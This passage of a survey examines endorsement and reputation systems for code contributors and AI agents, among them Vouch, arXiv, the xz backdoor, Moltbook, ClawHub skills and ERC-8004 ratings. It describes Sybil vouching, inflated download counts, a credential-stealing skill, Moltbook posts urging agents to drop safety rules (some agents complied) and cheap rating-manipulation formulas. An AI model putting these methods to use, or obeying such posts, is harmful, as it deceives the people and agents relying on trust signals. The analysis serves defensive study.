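One commenter, chabad360, pointed out that anyone could create a batch of projects to raise a score and buy stars for them. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites research by Hao He and colleagues on 4.5 million suspected fake stars. Suppose a vouch added one point for each star on the vouching project. If a real project with 500 stars vouched for D, D would score 500. M's twenty fakes could each open a project, get 30 fake stars and vouch for T, who would then score 600.

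chabad360 suggested a method closer to PageRank, which would reward people for being vouched in a diverse range of projects. rosslazer liked the idea. But an attacker can invent a diverse range of projects as easily as a long list of them, and counting different partners is what put T ahead of the honest agents in the TrustChain draft. A score that started from projects A already trusts would hold up better, though it would no longer be the same for everyone.

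Automatic approval could also make the index count its own approvals as new endorsements. If a project added everyone the index approved to its own file, the crawler would find those entries on its next visit and count them, although no maintainer had reviewed the people added.

### Adoption and criticism

Vouch had 3,024 stars on GitHub by 16 February, eleven days after Hashimoto created its page there. Stars show interest more than use, however, and rosslazer explained Vouchbook's crude formula by saying there was "so little adoption of vouch".

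Other projects with the same problem have often chosen blunter methods. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular projects, the most common countermeasure was to close suspect pull requests (48.4%). Robles and German's *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes five projects that restrict outside code but still invite bug reports and discussion. Of the five, only Ghostty uses vouching. OpenAI's Codex takes code by invitation, and the web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests.

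GitHub has built some of the same controls into its site. In 2026 it let projects switch off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, and it later added limits on outsiders, with exemptions for trusted contributors. Vouch may still appeal to projects that want a list they can take to another host, since its list is a plain text file. Hashimoto (2026) announced such a move in April in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub*.

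Nobody seems to have measured whether Vouch reduces the number of bad requests, or how many good contributors it deters. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) warns that such restrictions may hinder legitimate contributors and leaves the size of the effect to future research. The effect is hard to measure because maintainers do not review the requests that the check closes automatically, so they never learn how many were good.

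Some developers objected that Vouch is gatekeeping. According to gu-log, Hashimoto replied that maintainers already decide whose code gets in whenever they review a request, and that Vouch records that decision publicly. Maintainers do already make the final decision, but they base it on the code, which no one has looked at when Vouch blocks a stranger.

Robles and German make the more specific criticism that maintainers who choose whom to admit may reproduce their existing circle, because people tend to form ties with others like themselves. Future maintainers come from the people admitted, so the circle may stay narrow for years. Personal ties matter little if maintainers admit anyone who writes a polite introduction, but then the filter stops only people who would not bother to write one.

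Maintainers who want more than an introduction may look at a newcomer's profile, but profiles are easy to embellish. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) describes GitHub users who comment on issues that others have already resolved, claim to belong to well-known organisations, or display statistics from someone else's account.

### Tangled's personal vouches

Tangled, a code-sharing site built on the same protocol as the social network Bluesky, launched a related feature in 2026. Its vouches come from individual users, so they support local trust and need no project list. In oppi.li's *2026-18* (2026), one of the site's developers reported already finding "great value" in identifying trustworthy pull requests through a personal network. This is weak evidence that the feature works, because the developer helped build the site and was writing just after the launch.

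Soon afterwards the developers added evidence to vouches. oppi.li's *2026-19* (2026) explains that when a user receives a pull request, Tangled suggests vouching for or denouncing the sender. It attaches a link to the pull request, which the user's circle can then see.

In most endorsement graphs, A can see that C vouches for M but not why. On Tangled, A could follow the link to read the code that impressed C, and might notice if C had been careless. But if M had won C over with a good piece of work, as in the example graph, the evidence would look convincing to A too.

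### arXiv's endorsers

arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, has a similar system. An author new to a subject area may need an endorsement from an established author in that area. Authors can endorse others once they have posted enough papers in the area, counting only those between three months and five years old. Endorsers should know the newcomer or see the paper, and check that the paper suits the subject, but they do not have to check that it is correct.

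arXiv used to let many newcomers skip this step if they had an email address from a recognised university or research institute, but it stopped doing so on 21 January 2026, according to its *latest news* page. According to a news digest from Library Learning Space (2026), Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the change responds to a rise in fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them AI-generated. He said it was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. Requiring a university address could not discourage them, because universities give one to every student.

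arXiv's endorsements can form longer chains than Vouch's. A vouched contributor cannot vouch for others, but an endorsed author who posts enough papers becomes an endorser automatically. An attacker would need time to exploit this, since recent papers do not count. The rule also treats writing papers as proof of being able to judge other authors, and so derives referral trust from direct trust.

A newcomer needs only one endorsement and can try another endorser after a refusal, although arXiv asks people not to send requests in bulk. Endorsers therefore do much of the screening. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist who reports getting more requests because of generative AI, has published three requirements for applicants, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile. Other endorsers refuse all requests from strangers, which leaves honest newcomers without academic contacts in the same position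 as Scuttlebutt users whom nobody follows.

Endorsement happens once, before an author's first paper in an area, and does not control what they post later. arXiv has since added a penalty that applies to later papers. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension.

### The xz backdoor

Such a penalty works on people who want to keep their accounts. It would not have deterred the attacker who, as *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts, used the name Jia Tan and spent more than two years earning trust in the xz compression project. The attack nearly caused a disaster, which prompted the search for a new kernel web of trust.

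Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, and more useful ones followed. In the spring of 2022, two other accounts, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", began complaining that the project was too slow and needed a new maintainer. Lasse Collin, who ran it alone and unpaid, replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. A co-maintainer's contributions did not need anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

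Tan waited another fourteen months, then in February 2024 hid a backdoor in some of the project's test files and published a release with an altered script that installed it. On several widely used Linux systems, the backdoor would have let Tan run commands without logging in. In late March the developer Andres Freund found it while investigating a bug and alerted the Linux distributors before most of them had put the release into their stable versions.

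Vouch would almost certainly have let Tan in if xz had used it. Tan's early patches were good, so a maintainer would have had good reason to vouch for Tan. Once Tan had write access, the automatic check would have skipped Tan's requests. Tan could also have vouched for others, such as "Hans Jansen", probably another invented person, who sent patches in 2023 that prepared the way for the backdoor. Any project that imported xz's list would then have admitted Jansen as well.

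Kumar and Ens, the accounts that pressed Collin to step aside, were probably fakes too. Most defences in this field assume that fake identities will endorse one another, and try to limit how much those endorsements count. Kumar and Ens had no standing in any graph and didn't need it, because they put pressure directly on Collin, the one honest person whose endorsement mattered. He would still have read their emails even if a formula had given their opinions no weight.

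Freund caught the backdoor by studying how the software behaved, which did not require him to judge whether Tan was trustworthy. Comparing the published package with the project's source code might also have helped. It would have revealed the altered script, which was only in the package, although packages often contain extra files of that kind for legitimate reasons.

The attack required two years of competent work, which is a lot for a person, but an AI agent that writes good patches could build up trust in many projects at once, under a different name in each. After the attack was discovered, shared lists could have spread a denouncement of Jia Tan to every project that imported them, but by then the attacker no longer needed the name.

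## Moltbook, ClawHub and how language-model agents judge their peers

Vouch relies on human maintainers to decide whom to let in. On Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January 2026, AI agents rate one another. As on Reddit, they post, comment, and vote posts and comments up or down. The votes an agent receives add up to its karma, a global reputation score.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer and accounts. The agents gain abilities by installing skills, which are files of instructions, often with scripts attached. ClawHub, a public registry of skills, counts how often users download each one. Moltbook and ClawHub both ranked content by totals that anyone could influence.

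### Votes and karma

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days for *Form Without Function*. The posts had received about 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes. Downvotes were therefore about 0.6% of all votes on posts, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit. The comments had received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of them had no upvotes.

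Moltbook's instructions explain much of this. Every 30 minutes, an agent fetches a checklist from the site's server and works through it. The checklist told agents to read the feed and consider commenting or posting, but at first it did not tell them to vote. Agents ignored the site's general advice to upvote good posts until the checklist included it as an explicit step. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether agents could tell good posts from bad ones, since most were not trying to.

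Karma was a poor measure of an agent's contribution. Its correlation with an agent's total activity was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Upvotes had a similarly weak correlation with post length (0.06), though length is a crude measure of quality. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could account for at most about 31,000 points.

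Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such accounts received their karma from outside the normal voting. Inflated votes may explain it. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports four posts from the first nine days with scores between 586,000 and 731,000, far above anything in the later data. One agent had also publicised a flaw in the voting system that allowed many votes at once. The site may have later corrected the posts' scores but left the accounts' karma in place.

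Zhang and colleagues also report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk other agents out of their safety rules, scored six times as high on average as other posts. But those same four posts account for more than half of the attack posts' total score, so the average is a better measure of vote inflation than of what agents liked. The replies are better evidence of how agents reacted. About 7.5% of responses to attacks were defensive, such as warnings to others, 4.9% complied, and another 17% discussed the attack as an interesting philosophical position.

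### Who was behind the accounts

*Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of 88 accounts per person. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, said he could register a million agents in minutes.

Some owners clearly coordinated their accounts, although having many accounts does not prove an attack. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as matching names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names.

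People could also pose as agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that a person could pass Moltbook's test for new posts by hand or with a language model's help, and cites an estimate that people may have influenced a majority of active accounts. The estimate relies partly on timing, since an automated agent tends to post at regular intervals. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) objects that irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author, because a message or a technical fault can also wake an agent off schedule. Some accounts were certainly automated. One, eudaemon_0, posted pairs of comments, each more than 500 characters long, within thousandths of a second of each other.

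A bad configuration made even genuine accounts on Moltbook unreliable. Anyone who found a key in the site's public code could open its main database, which held every agent's credentials, and post under any agent's name. Moltbook fixed this after researchers reported it. If agents had signed their posts with their own private keys, as Scuttlebutt users do, the leak would not have let anyone forge posts.

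### An inflated download count

The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested whether people would trust a popular skill from a stranger. Kirk (2026) describes in *Agents run amok* how O'Reilly wrote a harmless skill that contacted O'Reilly's server, uploaded it to ClawHub and inflated its download count. Many users then downloaded the skill, and a malicious version could have stolen their data.

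The test had no control group, so it does not show how many people would have installed the skill without the inflated count. But it does show that the count gave them little information. A download does not mean that anybody read the skill, or even that a person was involved. In the example graph, M's twenty fakes could download T's skill a thousand times each, and A would see 20,000 downloads without seeing who made them.

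ClawHub did little checking of its own. OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* notes that a publisher needed only a skill file and a week-old GitHub account. The registry required no signature or security review. Nolan reports that attackers uploaded 14 fake skills within days, disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools, and that one reached the front page.

Moltbook gave attackers a place to advertise. 10a Labs classed 1.5% of 228,684 posts as malicious, including some that urged agents to install untrusted skills. (Its widely quoted figure of 18% for harmful posts consists mostly of "manipulative" ones, a category that it admits may be too broad.)

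### Chains of names

Some agents on Moltbook discussed how to vet skills. *Moltbook Weekly*, a blog written by an AI agent, reports that an agent called Rufio scanned all 286 skills then on ClawHub and found one that stole credentials while posing as a weather service (BornAgainBeardy, 2026). As a remedy, eudaemon_0 proposed in a widely read post that every skill come with a chain naming who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* reproduces the proposal (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

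The idea came from the isnad, the chain of narrators that accompanies a hadith (a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did). Islamic scholars examined each narrator's character and memory, and compared the narrator's reports with those of others. A weak narrator weakened the whole chain. Lewis traces the idea's arrival on Moltbook to a comment on 29 January in which AI-Noon, the assistant of a Muslim household in Singapore, described the isnad.

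Moltbook's agents did not keep good track of where this idea came from. Lewis counted 4,618 posts and comments by other agents that mention the isnad, and 69% of them name neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0. In the rest, eudaemon_0 appears 42 times as often as AI-Noon.

A chain of names has a clear advantage over a download count for skills, because an agent, A, can check whether it trusts anyone in the chain. Suppose T writes a skill, F1 audits it and F2 vouches for it. If A trusts none of them, it gives their signatures no weight, and eighteen more from signers it doesn't trust would not change that. If M writes a skill and C, whom A trusts, mistakenly approves it, A may install it, but it will know who was responsible.

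An audit also covers only what the auditor saw. A new version needs a new audit, and some skills fetch further instructions after installation. Moltbook's skill fetches its checklist this way, so an audit of the installed file would not cover instructions fetched later.

### What developers built

Several projects took up the idea, but most of what they built differs from the proposal. The closest match is *Skill Isnad Chain*, a 23-line document with a sample file that lists a skill's author and auditor with their signatures.

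In *$ISNAD*, Rapi proposed that auditors vouch for skills by depositing tokens. An auditor would earn a return on safe skills and lose the deposit if a skill contained malware. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026. Rapi did release a scanner, *isnad-scan*, which searches a skill's files for malicious patterns. It can find known types of attack without any endorsers, but it does not show who has vouched for the skill.

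AgentVouch's *On-Chain Reputation Oracle for AI Agents* describes a service on the Solana blockchain where agents deposit digital dollars to vouch for one another. Other agents can look up these vouches and any disputes before they hire or pay an agent. The deposits make twenty fake endorsements more expensive than one, but an attacker can still profit if the theft is worth more than the deposits.

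Other agents on Moltbook preferred transaction histories recorded through ERC-8004, a proposed registry for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. BornAgainBeardy argued for a simpler approach, in which the agent's software enforces a list of what each skill may access. A weather skill that requests passwords would then stand out, and the software could refuse. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* also recommends such lists, as well as signed tools. Access limits reduce the damage from a mistaken endorsement, although a skill that needs passwords can still misuse them.

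Researchers have also applied the isnad to facts that pass from agent to agent. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) attaches a chain to each claim, grades every agent that has handled it and holds back claims with a weak link. It judges the content separately, so a good chain is not enough to get an implausible claim accepted. In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, holding back claims with weak links and looking for support from independent chains both worked. But the grading procedure missed the least reliable narrator, which such a system most needs to find.

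### Learning which peers to believe

A chain of names helps A only if A knows which of them to believe. An agent can learn this from experience if it keeps a record, but Dube and colleagues found that Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory of one another.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested whether language models can use such a record. An agent had to answer a question after seeing other agents' answers to it. It also saw how these peers had answered several earlier questions, usually five. The researchers define this history as excluding the correct answers, so the agent has to work out who was right.

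Researchers first trained small models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, by rewarding correct final answers. They then switched the peers' roles for the last question. A model that relied on the peers' record should have followed the wrong peer and done much worse, but most models did not. For instance, when one model could see its peers' reasoning on maths problems, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it was judging the current answers and largely ignoring the record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% it reached when trained to work alone.

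Epistemic Context Learning separates the two judgements:

1. The agent sees only the history. It writes a profile of each peer and, in one version, names the most reliable.
2. The agent sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer sees the history. It then gives its own answer.

For small models, the researchers added a reward for naming the reliable peer. Without the separation, this reward lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 73.0% to 62.2%, because a model that saw everything at once learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

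The main tests used four peers and two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In the hostile version, one peer always gave the correct answer, and the other three gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly when it saw only the peers' final answers.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: alone | Peers, no history | Peers, with the method | GPQA: alone | Peers, no history | Peers, with the method |
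|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 | 91.1 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

The method helped every model in the table. Zhou and colleagues also stress that the small Qwen model with the method beats one about eight times its size without it. In the table, this is true on MMLU-Pro but not on GPQA. The samples were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so Gemini's rise from 90% to 100% on GPQA is a difference of four questions.

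The setting was also easier than an open network, because one reliable peer was always present and the agent was told to find it. In an open network, Agent A may meet a group in which every peer is lying, and a method that always names a most reliable peer will then name a liar.

A peer's good record can also mislead a model. When the researchers switched the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The drop confirms that the method makes models use the record, but the method also helps an attacker who behaves well first, as Jia Tan did in the xz project. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying on a peer that later fails or falls under an attacker's control.

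These experiments concern peers that answer questions. A could treat endorsers the same way, by recording how the agents that B and C vouched for turned out and trusting B's and C's later endorsements accordingly. C's mistake about M would then lower A's trust in C's endorsements without affecting A's opinion of C's other work.

### Whether trust in one task should count in another

If D has translated many contracts well, that may be evidence of how well it would summarise one. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied how far a record on some tasks extends to others, using published results from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for things like payments and music. They compared 14 agents, each a different combination of language model and supporting software, on 168 tasks in seven apps.

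Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record gave an average score of 0.743 out of 1. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 0.784, a gain of 0.041. Different agents were best at phone, payment and music tasks. The true gain is probably smaller, because the best agents were chosen and scored on the same tasks, which favours choosing by app. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

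Separate scores need more data, since an agent may have a long record in one skill and almost none in another. Xia and Wang therefore let an agent's score in one skill borrow from related skills:

score = Σ wₖnₖoₖ / Σ wₖnₖ

Here oₖ is the agent's average result in skill k, nₖ is the number of recorded attempts, and wₖ is the weight. The skill in question has a weight of 1, related skills have a smaller weight β, and unrelated skills have a weight of 0. In simulations where agents had very different strengths and only one recorded attempt per skill, borrowing from related skills cut the average loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%, from 0.176 to 0.107.

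But borrowing lets an attacker turn an easy success into a reputation for something harder. Suppose D has translated 20 contracts with an average result of 0.9. T has never translated anything but has formatted one document perfectly, and the system treats formatting as related to translation with β = 0.1. T's score for translation is then

(0.1 × 1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

so T gets the job ahead of D. The weight cancels out, and so does the number of formatting jobs. One is enough, and T did not have to lie about it.

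Xia and Wang simulated this attack on the AppWorld data. An agent with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no ability with the phone app was assigned the phone tasks, and the loss compared with the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94. Limiting the number of easy tasks did not help, since one was enough, and neither did lowering β. Borrowing only between correlated skills also failed, because agents that were good at notes tended to be good at phone tasks.

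The defence that worked was to give agents no credit for related work until they had a record in the skill itself. This reduced the attacker's gain to zero, but it also means that honest newcomers need a trial job before their related work counts. An attacker can get past the rule by attempting the harder skill, since even a failed attempt creates a record. In the example, T could fail one translation and would then need more than 90 perfect formatting jobs to overtake D.

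The cancellation also depends on a formula that doesn't account for the amount of evidence. If the system started every agent with one imaginary translation scored at 0.5, T would score about 0.55 after its single formatting job, well below D's 0.88. T would need more than 32 perfect formatting jobs to pass D, and a limit on easy tasks would then be useful.

Xia and Wang note that endorsements matter less when a program can verify results, as in AppWorld, because a verified record is equally good whoever passes it on. Endorsements matter more when results are hard to check, as with a translated contract. Systems that accept endorsements from anyone who is good at a task also treat evidence for direct trust (skill at the task) as evidence for referral trust (skill at judging others). Advogato did this with its Master certificates, and arXiv does it with published authors. The defence above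 suggests that an agent's endorsements should count only after a few of the agents it endorsed have turned out well.

### Endorsers that run the same model

When two agents with good records as endorsers both vouch for a third, the second endorsement may add very little if both endorsers run on the same language model. eudaemon_0 made this point on Moltbook, writing that if every narrator is the same scholar, "the chain doesn't add corroboration — it just adds length". The comment was a reply to a post claiming that most of the site's agents ran on Anthropic's Claude.

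The effect is easy to calculate. If each endorser is wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each endorser errs with probability p = 10%, the chance that two endorsers both err is 1% when their errors are independent, 5.5% when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when they always err together. Adding endorsers does not solve the problem, because when ratings are averaged, n endorsers are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty endorsers are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

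*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and suggests that their errors are substantially correlated. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or an architecture, but large and accurate models tended to make the same errors even when they shared neither. Using endorsers from several companies therefore helps, though probably less than one would hope.

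Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. B may therefore be too generous to a stranger that runs on the same model as B, even without intending to favour it.

The experiments on Epistemic Context Learning contain a weaker hint. In the version without deceptive peers, the reliable peer was Gemini 3 Flash, and the two Gemini models gained little from its input. Zhou and colleagues guess that it had no information the two models lacked. But the two models were already accurate and had little room to improve, and results for individual models varied too much on such small tests to settle the question.

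Endorsement graphs do not normally record any of this. If B and C run on the same model, requiring endorsements from both adds little protection for A, because the trick that worked on C will probably work on B.

Agent A could treat all endorsers that run the same model as one and cap their combined influence. To do this, it would need to know which model each endorser runs, and an attacker can misreport that. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by how much they share with the agent they audit. Its Grade 3 pairs models from different vendors with a deterministic verifier, a program that applies fixed checks and always gives the same result for the same input. Even a Grade 3 auditor can make the same mistake as the agent if the people who wrote the checks and the people who configured the agent both misunderstood the task.

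Two agents on the same model can still have different experience. If B and C each hired T for different contracts, and lawyers later found no errors in either translation, A has two useful pieces of evidence. But if B and C only read the translations themselves, both will miss any error that their model cannot recognise.

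## ERC-8004 and ERC-8107: open ratings and endorsement paths for AI agents

Agents that have hired T have information about its work that A cannot get by reading a translation, but A can use it only if they record it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, creates public registries where anyone can look up an agent and rate it. ERC-8107, a separate proposal, records which agents vouch for which others and checks whether a path of endorsements leads to an unfamiliar agent.

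### What an ERC-8004 rating contains

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe ERC-8004's three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a registration file listing the agent's services. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it had no confirmed deployment by May 2026. The Identity and Reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two blockchains that run the same kind of programs as Ethereum.

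Each rating contains:

- the number of the agent and the account of the reviewer
- a value, which may be negative and may have decimals
- two tags, in any words the reviewer likes, for what the value measures, such as uptime
- optionally, a link to a file with details, which can include a proof of payment

A reviewer can revoke a rating, but the record stays visible. The registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from the accounts that operate it. Any other account can rate any agent, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

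The registry has a function that averages an agent's ratings from a list of reviewers, which the caller must supply. It does not publish a score. The standard's designers knew that an average over all reviewers would be easy to manipulate, and expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues report that these services do not yet exist.

Agent A could use the list to get a simple form of local trust. Suppose each endorsement in the example graph is a rating of 100. If A includes every reviewer, T has an average of 100 from twenty ratings. If A includes only B and C, T has no ratings, however many fakes M adds. But C's mistaken rating of 100 for M would still mislead A about M.

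A would rarely learn anything about a stranger by using the registry this way. On Base, 28,592 agents had ratings, and the average reviewer had rated about nine of them. Even if A knew ten reliable reviewers who had all rated different agents, they would cover about 0.3% of the rated agents.

### Registrations and ratings up to May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

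| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
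| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are therefore not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had never had a registration file, and almost half of all registrations were made in batches. Most agents on BSC did have a valid file, but 49,187 agents across the three chains shared one stock description ("AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation"), and nearly all of them were on BSC. The shares of 3%, 4% and 15% may be too high, because they count agents whose files list a service, whether or not the service works as described.

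Some of the bulk registration has an innocent explanation. An account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate accounts, so the platform was probably registering agents for its users.

The ratings are also hard to compare. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Filtering by tag helps only partly, because reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both marks out of 5 and marks out of 100. Ratings of the same agent differ between blockchains. Of 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100. The correlation between the two was 0.05, so a high score on one chain was almost no help in predicting the score on the other.

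Few ratings come with any evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the chain, include neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services. Reviewers could have used a free service or paid some other way, so these figures do not prove that the ratings are invented, but A has no way to check most of them.

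### How one rating can move an average

The registry accepts values of up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so a single rating can outweigh any number of honest ones. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to any target τ with one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

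Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 stops this attack but leaves a slower one. To raise the average to τ, the attacker then needs

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80, for example, needs four more to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues looked at ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, and found that the median agent on each chain needed just one more perfect rating to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Each costs only the blockchain's transaction fee, so the median attack costs between $0.0027 on Base and $0.055 on Ethereum.

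Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments that they could trace to individual agents on Base. Among agents with at least one such payment, the median total was only $0.70, though that is still about 259 times the cost of the attack. An attacker would not necessarily gain that amount by changing a score, and the totals leave out payments that could not be assigned to one agent.

They recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which one extreme value cannot move far. This would make attacks harder, but most agents have so few ratings that a handful of fakes can outnumber the honest ones. If an agent on Base has four honest ratings, five fake ones are a majority and cost about 1.4 cents in fees.

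They also recommend tying each rating to a payment that the registry can verify. That would stop strangers from rating agents they have never paid, but it would do less against M. If one attacker controls both the fakes and T, the fakes can pay T for imaginary translations, and the attacker loses only the fees.

### How the study flags reviewers, and where it may err

A new blockchain account needs some of that chain's currency to pay fees before it can send transactions, so its first coins usually come from another account. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the one that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to a common source, even if they were active on different chains.

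Accounts that received their first coins from the same source can still have different owners. Many people get their first coins from a cryptocurrency exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. A platform that gives its users a little starting money would produce the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but report no similar exclusion for exchanges and no estimate of how many honest reviewers the method flags.

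This doubt matters most on Ethereum. Based on the shares in the table, flagged reviewers there wrote fewer than three ratings each on average. Unrelated customers of an exchange could easily produce that pattern, but an attacker with many throwaway accounts could also produce it.

The evidence is much stronger on BSC. The 45 or so flagged reviewers wrote an average of about 630 ratings each. One group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all ratings on the chain. The group gave a score of 70 in 73% of its ratings. Even if the method were wrong about everyone else, this group would still account for most of the chain's ratings.

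Coordinated ratings can also lower scores. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings from agents that also had other ratings, the median score on Ethereum fell by 11 points, which is consistent with the flagged reviewers promoting those agents. On BSC it rose by 9 points, so the flagged reviewers had been lowering scores there. They may have been attacking competitors, or running an automatic test that gave almost everything a 70.

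On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 ratings that included a proof of payment. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed proof means little, since nobody checks it. But they also found that 669 ratings on Base cited the reference number of a real payment, so more than 600 of those must have come from flagged reviewers. Anyone can copy a reference number from the public record, and an attacker can pay itself, but some of these reviewers may have been honest customers who shared a funder.

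The method also misses some attackers. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, and each account gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. The flagging rule ignores accounts first funded by a contract, so Xiong and colleagues had to find this group by other means. They propose that the registry limit the combined influence on a score of reviewers who share a funder. Such a limit would reduce the weight of honest reviewers who funded their accounts from the same exchange, and attackers could avoid it by funding their accounts through contracts.

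### ERC-8107: one good path is enough

The more fake ratings an agent receives, the higher its average under ERC-8004 can rise. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) uses paths of endorsements instead of aggregate ratings. It identifies agents by names such as alice.eth, which the Ethereum Name Service (ENS) links to blockchain accounts. The holder of one name endorses another name by signing a statement, which can have an expiry date and be limited to a single subject, such as commerce.

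The standard borrows its four trust levels from OpenPGP. "Unknown" means there is no statement, and "None" means the endorser has withdrawn its endorsement. "Marginal" expresses partial trust. "Full" means the endorser considers the other agent's judgement as good as its own checks.

ERC-8107 is designed for groups of agents that want to act together and need to decide whom to admit. The organiser chooses a gatekeeper, whose endorsements serve as the starting point. If A is the gatekeeper, an applicant gets in by presenting a path that passes these checks:

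1. The path starts at A, ends at the applicant, does not visit any agent twice and has no more than a set number of edges. The default is five, and the highest permitted limit is ten.
2. Every edge has at least a minimum trust level, normally Marginal, and no endorsement on the path has expired (an organiser can switch off the expiry check).
3. A has not denied anyone on the path, and no agent on it has denied the next one.
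4. If the organiser has named any anchors, such as well-known auditors, the path runs through at least one of them.

One path is enough, and more paths make no difference. Two Marginal endorsements never add up to a Full one, whereas GnuPG accepts a key with three marginal signatures. Searching a large graph on a blockchain would be expensive, so software outside the blockchain finds the path and the registry only checks it. Malicious search software could hide a valid path from A but could not get an invalid one accepted.

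Suppose every endorsement in the example graph is Full. The path from A through C, M and F1 to T has four edges and passes with the default settings. The other nineteen fakes make no difference, and M does not need F1 either, because it could endorse T directly. C's one mistaken endorsement is enough to admit T and anyone else M chooses, as long as the path stays within the length limit.

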